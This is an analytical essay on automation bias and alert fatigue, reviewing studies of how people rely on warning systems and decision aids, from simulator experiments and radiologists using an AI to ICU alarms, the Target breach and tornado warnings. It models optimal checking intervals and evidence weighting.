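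A warning system's reliability affects when people consider other evidence. A doctor whose monitor is usually wrong will ask the nurse how the patient looks before disregarding an alarm. If the monitor is usually right, the doctor may treat the patient without asking, and so miss an observation that could have exposed the occasional false alarm.

### How much checking is enough

Looking less often at a reliable system isn't necessarily a mistake, as the psychologist Neville Moray, among others, has argued. A simple model shows how to work out the right interval between looks. Let c be the cost of one look, λ the number of unannounced failures per hour, and h the harm done in each hour that a failure goes unnoticed. Someone who looks every T hours pays c/T per hour for looking. Each failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so the harm per hour is λhT/2. The total is lowest when

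T = √(2c / λh).

Under the model, if failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. If hourly visits are right for a monitor that misses a decline once in ten nights, a visit every ten hours is enough for one that misses a decline once in 1,000 nights. A nurse who follows this optimal schedule will discover a missed decline five hours late on average, and an investigator might well call that complacent. The model assumes that harm builds up steadily. A patient who is bleeding internally gets worse much faster and needs more frequent visits. But for any monitor that sometimes fails, the best schedule under the model always includes some visits.

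To establish complacency, researchers need to record when people look at the raw data, for example with eye-tracking or a display that makes them open the data, and compare the time between looks with the best interval. Counting missed events isn't enough, because someone who looks at sensible intervals will still miss some events between looks, and someone who hardly ever looks may miss few by luck.

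The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues does not meet this standard. It measured how many failures people caught, and the people whose routine kept changing had good reason to watch it more closely. The results show that a steady record reduces the detection of failures when people are busy, but not that people watched less than they should have. The unannounced events in Skitka's experiment have the same limitation. Nobody told the students how to weigh missed gauges against their score on the joystick task, so we cannot say how many misses were too many.

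Following the wrong directives is harder to excuse than missing the unannounced events. A student could catch a wrong directive by glancing at the right gauge or the map when the aid gave it, without having to keep scanning the gauges. The aid gave about 94 directives, six of them wrong, so roughly one glance in 16 would reveal an error, compared with one look in 100 for unannounced gauge events. If the students had been rationing their attention sensibly, they should have caught a larger share of the wrong directives than of the unannounced events. Instead they followed 65% of the wrong directives and missed 41% of the unannounced events. Some may have glanced at the gauge and believed the aid anyway, a possibility Skitka later tested with written scenarios.

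Sometimes people have no time to check. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias, even when contrary evidence was available. A nurse with 30 patients who never makes the hourly visits may be giving each patient as much attention as anyone could, and training in vigilance would not give the nurse more time. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to the word "over-reliance" because it can misrepresent why people miss things when they use alerting systems, and because it leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

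## Do people discount evidence they have seen?

The simulator experiments don't show what people do when they have looked at another source, understood that it contradicts the machine, and must choose between the two. A doctor who has read the nurse's note faces this choice, as does an officer who has heard the lookout's report while the sensor is silent.

### Putting a number on discounting

If we take logarithms in Bayes' rule, multiplying the likelihood ratios becomes adding them. We can then give each source a weight, to describe how a real person departs from the rule:

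log-odds after = log-odds before + w(machine) × log LR(machine) + w(human) × log LR(human)

LR stands for likelihood ratio. The economist David Grether used weights like these in 1980 to describe errors in judging probabilities. If the sources are independent, both weights should be 1. A source with a weight of 0 has no effect on the person's belief. If the person discounts the human source, w(human) is too low. Giving the machine a weight above 1 can lead to the same decision, even when w(human) is 1.

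At the guard post, the officer should send a patrol when the combined likelihood ratio is above 2. If one attack in five would come from people able to disable the sensor, its silence and the lookout's report have a combined ratio of 2.2. An officer who gives the report a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 gets about 1.8 and doesn't send a patrol. If the sensor catches only 10% of attacks, the combined ratio is 9.2, and even an officer who gives the report half its proper weight gets 2.9 and sends one. So we can't tell from one decision how much the officer discounted the lookout's report.

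A low weight can also come from a mistaken belief about how strong the evidence is. An officer who thinks the lookout's reports have a likelihood ratio of about 3, when it is really 10, behaves like one who knows the right figure but gives the report half its weight. An officer who never heard the report behaves like one who gave it no weight. To measure discounting, researchers therefore have to make sure that people took in the evidence and knew how strong it was, and they have to collect more than one decision from each person.

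### Three scenarios with the reliability stated

Skitka wrote three scenarios that gave readers both the automated advice and the gauge readings, so nobody could fail to check the gauges. In the airplane scenario, students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The flight computer reported a fire in engine 1 and recommended shutting it down, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing.

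After checking that the students understood this, Skitka asked each of them to make 18 decisions. Each time, she told them whether the nearest airport was close or far away and how reliable the computer and the gauges were (50%, 80% or 90%, although her report sometimes gives the top figure as 99%). Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1. The other two scenarios used the same scoring.

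| Scenario | Students | What the computer and gauges disagreed about | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 70 | Which engine to shut down | 0.01 |
| Car | 69 | Whether to stop or drive home | −0.01 |
| Nuclear plant | 61 | Whether to shut down the reactor | 0.04 |

All three averages were effectively zero. Skitka concluded that people don't discount other information just because a computer contradicts it, and that the students in the flying task probably hadn't looked at the gauges.

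An average of zero could result from some people discounting the gauges and others discounting the computer. In the airplane study, the most common individual averages were −0.33 and 0.33, but the study's design could explain this without any discounting. The computer was more reliable in six of the 18 decisions, the gauges in another six, and the two were equally reliable in the rest. A student who always followed the more reliable source, and sided with the computer in every tie, would follow the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for an average of 0.33. Many students may therefore have used the stated reliability figures properly and favoured one source only in the ties, where either choice was equally likely to be right.

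The scenarios could still have missed mild discounting. If the computer is 80% reliable and the gauges are 90% reliable, their likelihood ratios are 4 and 9. A student would have to give the computer almost 1.6 times as much weight as the gauges to choose it over them. A smaller difference would affect only the ties.

In the airplane scenario, both sources recommended action. In the other two scenarios, one source recommended action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. For half the students, the computer raised the alarm, and for the other half, the gauges did. In the nuclear scenario, the average score was 0.36 when the computer recommended a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did, which means that students followed whichever source raised the alarm in just under 70% of their decisions.

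The car scenario had a similar result. The driver had to decide whether to stop because of a possible loss of oil pressure. In eight of the nine combinations of reliability, students were more willing to follow a source if it recommended stopping. This preference for action appeared when the car was in a safe neighbourhood, but not in a dangerous one, where stopping was also risky.

Skitka calls this a bias towards action, but it may have been good judgement. Suppose the gauges are 80% reliable and indicate that the reactor is overheating, while the computer is 90% reliable and indicates that it is fine. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, there is still a 31% chance that the reactor is overheating. Most people would accept a power cut of a few hours to avoid that chance of releasing radioactivity. The students didn't know how often the reactor overheats or exactly how bad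 each mistake would be, so we can't work out how often they should have shut it down.

One version of the nuclear scenario resembles the case where a lookout reports something and the sensor gives no warning. The gauges indicated trouble, but the computer had sounded no alarm and a manual recheck had found nothing wrong. Students mostly shut the reactor down anyway, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people dismissed warnings that a machine didn't confirm. But gauges are also instruments, so the result may not apply to warnings from people. A nurse or a lookout has no stated reliability, and whoever receives the report may have opinions about the person who made it.

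### Three routes to the same mistake

Reading evidence in a scenario is easier than finding it during a busy task. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded which evidence people looked at before they followed a wrong recommendation, then asked them what they had seen.

In the second of their two experiments, 88 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and offered to manage the repair. Students could check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they had to click on each reading to see it for ten seconds, so the researchers could record every reading each student opened. According to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same students by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, the students first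 practised for about four hours, passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand, and were warned to cross-check every diagnosis before confirming it.

The aid gave a wrong diagnosis after 5 or 20 correct ones in a row. The simulation stopped when the student accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis. The student then had to say what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had checked and how those readings related to each other. Eleven of the 88 students accepted the wrong diagnosis.

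| Route to the error | What the student did | Students | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete checking | Did not open all the readings needed to test the diagnosis | 6 | 55% |
| Looking without taking in | Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 | 36% |
| Active discounting | Opened them all, reported the contradiction and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 | 9% |

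Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which is what they would have seen if the aid had been right. The flow had actually been much lower. The one student who knew about the contradiction gave no clear reason for accepting the aid's diagnosis.

With only 11 errors, the true share due to active discounting could be anywhere from under 1% to about 41%. Of the 77 students who caught the mistake, 73 could recall every reading they had needed to check. So across both groups, as far as the questions could establish, 74 students took in the contradictory evidence and 73 of them acted on it.

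In the first experiment, 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had not completed their checks, but the other 11 had opened every reading they needed. Students who caught the error had spent much longer than usual on the readings that contradicted the aid, but students who opened some or all of these readings and missed the error had not. Manzey and colleagues took this as a sign that the students who missed it were checking without paying much attention. They added the questions to the second experiment to test this idea.

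Failing to take in a reading and discounting it are harder to tell apart than the table suggests. A student who expected a normal flow may have noticed the low one and explained it away, or misremembered it after accepting the aid's diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues thought biased interpretation unlikely, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the aid.

But that clarity also gave students little opportunity to discount the evidence. A student who noticed the low flow didn't have to weigh it against the aid's good record, because the low flow proved that the aid was wrong. A doctor can more easily give too little weight to the nurse's remark that a patient looks pale, because the remark proves nothing by itself.

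Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment in which Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots automated aids for dealing with ice on the aircraft. When an aid was wrong, pilots did worse than they did without one, mainly because they followed its advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. They didn't have to open a display to get this evidence, but they may have been too busy to notice it, so the result doesn't prove that they discounted it.

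### Radiologists who gave the machine too little weight

The most direct measurements of the weights come from radiology, and they suggest the opposite. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and give the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. Alongside each X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The AI used only the X-ray. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, since many of the conditions have no definitive test.

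By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy didn't improve. Their accuracy improved when the AI predicted with high confidence that an abnormality was absent, and fell when its prediction was uncertain.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading. They used data from the 68 radiologists who read the same cases both with and without the AI. About half of them waited at least two weeks before seeing a case again, which made them less likely to remember it. The others read each case first without the AI and then with it.

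Agarwal and colleagues took the log-odds from each radiologist's estimate without the AI, which already reflected both their own reading and the base rate. They used a machine-learning model to estimate how far the AI's prediction should have moved those odds, and compared this with how far the radiologist's estimate had moved. Radiologists may read the same X-ray slightly differently on two occasions, so the researchers used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for this.

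In the best-fitting version of the model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own reading a weight of 0.88. Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, and the AI then provides independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The radiologist's estimate should rise to 71%, but with these weights it rises to only 35%.

The radiologists' other mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same image. Versions of the model that assumed the radiologists allowed for this overlap fitted the data much worse.

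Ignoring the overlap can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance, which by itself is a reason for more concern. But suppose the radiologist has looked at the image and thinks the chance is 60%, and the AI usually gives about 70% for images that look this bad. The AI's 30% is then reassuring, so the radiologist should lower the estimate. A radiologist who ignores the overlap will instead raise it, to about 67% with the estimated weights.

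According to Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists who ignored the overlap would adjust their judgment in the wrong direction in response to the AI's evidence in 22.5% of assessments. In another 52.4%, they would adjust in the right direction but could go too far. The AI made the radiologists less accurate in both groups of cases. In the remaining 25.1%, it made them considerably more accurate, which roughly cancelled out the losses.

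These radiologists discounted the AI's output rather than their own reading. The weight on their own reading was 0.88, slightly below 1, but it was 1.00 or 1.02 in the versions that fitted less well, so it is weak evidence that the AI made them doubt themselves. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists combined the evidence badly or misjudged how good the AI was. In a survey at the end, only 16% said the AI was inaccurate. The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and the radiologists had seen only 50 examples of its output beforehand. People who had used a better system for years might give it more weight.

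Another test in the experiment is closer to the nurse's note. The clinical history included the treating doctor's notes. If the AI had led radiologists to discount these, the history should have helped them less when the AI was present. On average, the history brought their estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' opinion, and Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in this benefit between readings with and without the AI. But the benefit was so small that they could easily have missed a partial loss. The history also included vital signs and laboratory results, and some of the doctors' notes contained hardly any clinical information, so we can't tell how much weight the radiologists gave to the doctors' own observations.

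### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports that people rejected correct advice from an AI far more often than they followed wrong advice. The participants were 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. They had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

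In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. The public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of trials and the cadets in 44.4%. The paper calls the first error automation bias and the second algorithm aversion.

The figures for algorithm aversion are probably much too high. They seem to cover every easier round with AI advice, whether or not the AI disagreed with the participant, because the number of trials is about what we would expect in that case. The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so the figures would mean that people rejected correct advice about 90% of the time. More likely, the figures include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. A cadet who correctly identified a hostile aircraft, learned that the AI agreed and kept the answer would count as averse to algorithms.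 So the paper doesn't establish that rejecting correct advice was the more common mistake.

The figures for wrong advice are easier to interpret because they count only people who changed their answer to match the advice. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, *What is Human in Judgment?* estimates that when the AI was wrong, the public followed it in 18.2% of trials and the cadets in 8.3%. In most of these trials, people in both groups kept their own answer or had already made the same mistake as the AI.

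The cadets' training may not explain the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after three more years of public experience with AI. The public also scored only 52% in practice, about what guessing would give, while the cadets scored 77%, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of this, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

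It is also hard to say how much weight the advice deserved. The AI was right half the time in choosing between two options, so its advice provided no information and deserved a weight of zero. But the participants knew only whether the AI had undergone extensive testing or was still being tested, and a sensible person might have given it considerable weight based on that description.

### Advice from a machine or from another person

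In the aircraft test, about half the advice supposedly came from a human analyst rather than an AI, but the source made little difference. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, the public changed their answers in 12.1% of trials after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice, while the cadets did so in 6.5% and 6.1%. Testing affected the cadets more than the source did. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when it had not.

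Other experiments have found a clear preference for machines. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore named this "algorithm appreciation" in 2019. They asked people to make an estimate, gave them advice and let them revise their answer. If someone guesses that a person in a photograph weighs 70 kilograms, receives an estimate of 80 and changes the answer to 73, the advice has moved the answer 30% of the way. People moved their answers further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

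This preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than someone else's. Experienced forecasters who worked on national security for the US government also relied on the algorithm less than ordinary people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Seeing a machine make mistakes can reverse the preference. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some people watch a statistical model make forecasts before choosing whether to rely on it or on a human forecaster. Those who had watched the model were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. The researchers named this reaction algorithm aversion, and Agarwal and colleagues compare the radiologists' neglect of the AI to this aversion.

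A single failure also had a lasting effect on the students supervising the space capsule. Half of them had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Manzey and colleagues found that these students' trust fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Two of these 44 students accepted the later wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the longer sessions, those who had seen an early failure also opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to check correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. This reaction was sensible because they could keep using the aid's correct advice while checking it more carefully. People in the 2015 experiments could not do this because they had to choose between the model and the human.

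Much of the apparent conflict between these results may come from whose judgment the machine was compared with. The radiologists weighed the AI against their own reading, and the cadets against their own identification. People who already have an opinion often give too little weight to advice of any kind. In the experiments on algorithm appreciation, the alternative to the machine was usually another person, and people gave the machine more weight.

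When a lookout reports movement but the sensor is silent, the officer is also choosing between a machine and another person. We therefore can't infer from the radiologists' confidence in their own readings whether the officer will believe the lookout. The lookout, who saw the movement, might underweight the sensor even if the officer relies on it too much.

### What carries over to working analysts

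The experiments make it unlikely that people automatically dismiss evidence whenever a computer contradicts it. Students who could see both sources and knew how reliable each was generally followed the more reliable one, and trained students who took in a clear contradiction almost always acted on it. Incomplete or inattentive checking explains more of the observed errors than automatic dismissal does. If an analyst followed a machine that was wrong, an investigator should first find out whether the analyst opened the contrary report and understood it.

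Reports from people are usually less clear than a nitrogen flow reading. An intelligence analyst may read that soldiers across a border are training in an unusual way, which could mean either an attack or an exercise. The report may have no known accuracy, and it may come from someone junior whose earlier warnings came to nothing. All of this gives the analyst more room to discount the report, for good reasons or bad ones. The experiments deliberately removed most of these complications. They also lasted only hours, while Manzey and colleagues point out that habits of relying on automation usually develop over months and years.

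Events were also far more common in the experiments than in most warning work. The students knew that something was wrong with the capsule whenever the aid gave a diagnosis. Like the officer at the guard post, an analyst watching for a surprise attack may give a report full weight and still be right not to act. An observer could easily mistake that for discounting.

Researchers could measure w(human) more directly by giving working analysts past cases with known outcomes. The analysts would estimate the probability of an event from a human report alone and then, some weeks later, from the report and a sensor's output together. The researchers would need to know how often such reports had been right and how far they overlapped with what the sensor detected. They could then use the method of Agarwal and colleagues to distinguish analysts who discount a report from those who correctly judge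 that it adds little to the sensor's output.

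## How false alarms lead people to ignore warnings

People learn how far to trust an alarm from what they found when they responded to earlier ones. A nurse who has answered 20 alarms at a bedside and found a loose clip 19 times will probably walk more slowly next time, finish another job first or not go at all. This behaviour, called alert fatigue, can be a mistake or a sensible adjustment. It is easy to confuse with the behaviour of someone who has more alarms than anyone could read.

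### What repeated false alarms teach

An alarm can be worth answering even when it is probably false, as at the guard post. If answering a true alarm does 30 times as much good as any visit does harm, the nurse should go whenever the alarm has more than a 1 in 30 chance (about 3.3%) of being true.

A nurse who is new to the ward has to estimate the chance that an alarm is true. Suppose the nurse starts by expecting half the alarms to be true, but only as confidently as if they had seen one true alarm and one false one. After n false alarms in a row, the estimate is 1/(n + 2). It falls to 5% after 18 false alarms and below 3.3% after 29, when the nurse stops responding to the alarms.

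If 5% of the alarms are true, the nurse should answer all of them. But there is a 23% chance that the first 29 will all be false. A nurse with this bad luck stops answering, and so doesn't find out which later alarms are true. The nurse may not discover the mistake until a patient is obviously harmed.

Some people answer a fraction of alarms rather than all or none. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) cites experiments by Bliss in which people responded in proportion to how likely they thought an alarm was to be true. On the ward, this would mean answering about 5% of the alarms. A nurse who chose them at random would miss about 95% of the emergencies. Answering so few makes sense only if the nurse can tell which alarms deserve a visit, for example by knowing which patients are unstable.

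People can also be too slow to stop responding to a bad warning. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a simulated production task with a warning indicator. The students partly adjusted their responses to how good the warnings were, but they kept responding to worthless ones throughout the experiment.

### Too many alarms to read

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up until a pipe failed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

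Even if the operators had trusted every alarm, they could still have missed the important ones, because nobody can read an alarm, work out what it means and act on it in 2.4 seconds. The plant really was in trouble, and a single fault can set off many alarms, as Wiener and Curry had noted about airliners. Later standards for alarm management limit how many alarms an operator should receive in a given time, because more accurate sensors would not have solved this problem.

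Doctors use the term alert fatigue both for ignoring alerts and for being tired by them. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about the alerts on their computers. Some dismissed familiar alerts without reading them. Others were tired by the effort of working out what each alert meant and how to respond. Many of those who recognised and dismissed alerts quickly didn't feel fatigued by them. Some doctors began reading alerts again after changing roles or making a mistake, but the old habit tended to return.

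### False alarms and misses in the laboratory

In principle, compliance should depend on how often alarms are true, and reliance on how often silence means nothing is wrong. False alarms should then reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students, who steered a drifting ball with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge's safe range changed every 30 seconds, and the needle left this range in half of the 80 trials.

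One group of students worked without an aid. Three other groups had an aid that gave a spoken alert when it detected a failure. The aid made no errors for one of these groups, gave 32 false alarms for another and missed 32 failures for the third. The students knew which type of error to expect.

| | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms that were true | 100% | 56% | 100% |
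| Silences that were correct | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| Average time to respond after a true alarm | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Ability to tell failures from normal readings (d′, higher is better) | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

Students whose aid missed failures answered its alarms as quickly as students with a perfect aid, so misses did not reduce compliance. False alarms made students take about four times as long to answer. These students also did worse than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials and had a sensitivity (d′) of 3.03.

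But the students who received false alarms still agreed with 93% of the true ones, so most of the delay probably came from checking the gauge first. They also accepted 35% of the false alarms. The average student believed about 11 false alarms and rejected about three true ones.

False alarms seemed to damage reliance too. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Yet even before any alarm, they steered worse than students with a perfect aid, which suggests they were looking at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues propose that people notice a false alarm at once but may overlook a miss, so false alarms do more to convince them that the whole aid is poor. They also cite an eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, in which frequent false alarms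 drew pilots' attention towards the raw data.

The students may have had a more sensible reason for looking. The aid with false alarms gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, between 5 and 12 seconds after the start, so working out the safe range in advance would have helped a student check the alarm that was almost certainly coming. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because the students with this aid took the longest to decide. But those students also had the most alarms to check, so they might have taken even longer without preparing. The experiment therefore shows that false alarms can divert attention even while the aid is silent, but not necessarily that people stop trusting the silence.

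These results weaken the case that *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* makes for extra false alarms, at least when alarms are hard to check.

### Alarms in intensive care

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive-care units at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days in March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

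Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Many true alarms didn't require action either. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

The 88.8% applies only to those six types, not to all 2.5 million alarms. Alarm counts vary greatly between hospitals and methods. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites an average of 350 alerts per bed per day at Johns Hopkins Hospital, and 771 in one of its units. It also cites a one-week count in a children's intensive-care unit, where 68% of 2,176 alarms were false and staff had set off another 26% while working. Only about 5% led to a change in treatment.

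These studies counted alarms but did not measure responses, so they show only that nurses had reason to become less responsive. Drew and colleagues also describe a patient's death that received wide publicity in 2010. The monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody on the unit recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed. They may have been right, although staff could also have been out of earshot or busy with another patient.

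### What an override rate measures

Prescribing alerts are easier to study because the computer records whether the doctor accepted or overrode each one. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that researchers should treat these alerts separately from monitor alarms. A monitor alarm comes from a measurement of the patient or an equipment fault, while a prescribing alert comes from software that applies a rule or a prediction to the patient's records.

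*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) reports that doctors consistently override more than 90% of drug interaction alerts. The paper includes a high override rate in its definition of alert fatigue, but many overrides may be correct. For example, the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may have already arranged the blood test that the alert recommends.

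Suppose 50 of every 1,000 alerts call for a change to the prescription. A careful doctor accepts those 50 and overrides the other 950, or 95%. A tired doctor who accepts 100 alerts at random overrides only 90%, but on average catches just five of the 50 that matter.

To measure fatigue, researchers have to judge whether each override was appropriate, then see whether doctors make more inappropriate ones as their exposure to alerts grows. Alruwaili and colleagues describe a study at several US hospitals that judged whether overrides were appropriate. Alerts about kidney function that took account of the patient's circumstances led to fewer inappropriate overrides than standard alerts. They also cite a British study in which doctors who received more alerts overrode a larger share. But a system that gives more alerts probably gives more useless ones, so doctors could override a larger share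 even if none of them were fatigued.

Override records can also miss some benefits of alerts. Newton and colleagues found that doctors sometimes valued alerts they overrode quickly, because the alerts had prompted them to consider a risk.

### Ignored alerts in computer security

In late 2013, attackers stole about 40 million payment-card numbers from the US retailer Target. Bloomberg Businessweek reported the following March that a detection system had flagged the attackers' software on 30 November and 2 December. Staff in Bangalore alerted Target's security team in Minneapolis, but the team took no effective action. The theft ended in mid-December, after federal officials had contacted the company.

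Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. If so, the team saw the alerts and misjudged them. People often cite this as a case of alert fatigue, and earlier false alarms may have influenced the team's judgement. To find out, we would need to know how many similar alerts the team had received and how many had been real.

Even an accurate detector can produce many useless alerts. Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed security analysts for a study published in 2022. The analysts attributed many of their false alarms to what the researchers call benign triggers, where the software correctly detects suspicious activity that has an innocent explanation. For example, an administrator's maintenance program may behave much like an intruder's. Analysts need to know their own organisation well to tell the difference,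 and checking takes time even when they do.

### Testing the cry-wolf effect

The fear that false alarms will make people ignore a real emergency is often called the cry-wolf effect. Tornado warnings are a way to test it outside the workplace, since about three-quarters of those in the United States are false. Forecasters call this share the false alarm ratio, which equals one minus the predictive value and is different from the false alarm rate.

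Lim and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis by Simmons and Sutter, who found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false alarm ratios. Their analysis accounted for how often tornadoes occurred, how strong they were and how much warning people had. But casualties are indirect evidence, because they don't show whether people ignored the warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of severe weather and asked what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. The researchers estimated that a ratio 20 percentage points higher reduced the odds of taking action by about a third.

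Yet most respondents seemed not to notice the false alarms. About 65% rated their frequency as 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of warnings were false in most areas. After the researchers allowed for other factors, a county's actual false alarm ratio also did not predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. If people didn't notice the false alarms, they probably didn't learn from them to ignore warnings. Counties with high ratios may differ in some other way that affects behaviour, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

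Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States. Participants thought 39% of warnings in their area were false, but the true average was about 87%. The actual percentage did not predict whether they had taken action. The difference from the earlier result is probably not just chance, because Lim and colleagues' odds ratios and p-values imply 95% confidence intervals that allow for at most about a 12% reduction in the odds of taking action for the same 20-point difference.

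People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, perhaps because those who take warnings seriously also notice more of the false ones. When participants explained why they had not acted, 459 said they didn't believe the alert was accurate, and 1,341 said they didn't think the storm was a threat. Another 868 said they had judged from previous experience that they were not in danger, which could be a cry-wolf effect or reasonable local knowledge.

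In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined 495 alerts that aircraft were in danger of coming too close together. They used records of what controllers did, which are better evidence than controllers' own accounts. Of the alerts, 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored more true alerts or responded more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

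The controllers could see the aircraft on radar, so they could judge an alert without relying on the system's past accuracy. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* also found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, many of which were brief. A lack of response is therefore poor evidence of alert fatigue in this job.

The study has limits. A related paper by the same group, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered only five facilities, so few that comparisons between them could easily miss a modest effect. False alerts can also be much more common than at these centres. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one area of West African airspace over 11 months were false.

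The evidence suggests that false alarms do the most damage when they are hard to check. A controller can check an alarm by glancing at two aircraft on a screen, but the students with the awkward gauge had to do arithmetic while steering. A family at home usually can't check a tornado warning for itself and has to decide whether to interrupt what it is doing.

### Ignoring alarms while trusting silence

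Alert fatigue and automation bias can affect the same person. A nurse whose monitor often gives false alarms but rarely misses an emergency can reasonably doubt its alarms and assume that patients are stable when it is silent, but may take both attitudes too far. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that nurses on general wards usually measure vital signs only every four to six hours. A continuous monitor can catch problems between these rounds, but not if staff ignore its alarms, and they may be tempted to skip rounds when it is silent.

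The silence after an ignored alarm can also mislead people. The monitors that Drew and colleagues studied first showed a silent message when the heart signal was noisy. If the noise continued, they stopped detecting abnormal rhythms and sounded an alarm to tell staff. A nurse who dismissed that alarm as another nuisance might then be reassured by the absence of rhythm alarms, although the monitor could no longer sound them.

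A doctor may click through most drug-interaction alerts but assume that a prescription is safe if no alert appears. Alruwaili and colleagues list both automation bias and high override rates among the hazards of electronic records. Some of the doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed complained that they got irrelevant alerts but not some useful ones, so they had to search for the information themselves. This is consistent with ignoring some alerts while depending on others, but neither paper measured how often the same doctors made both errors.

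### Whether distrust spreads to human warnings

An officer who has learned to ignore the sensor at a guard post might also start ignoring the lookout, but there is very little direct evidence on whether this happens. *Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) reports contagion effects from the errors of automated aids in a simulated aviation task, so distrust may spread from one machine to another. It may not spread in the same way from a machine to a person.

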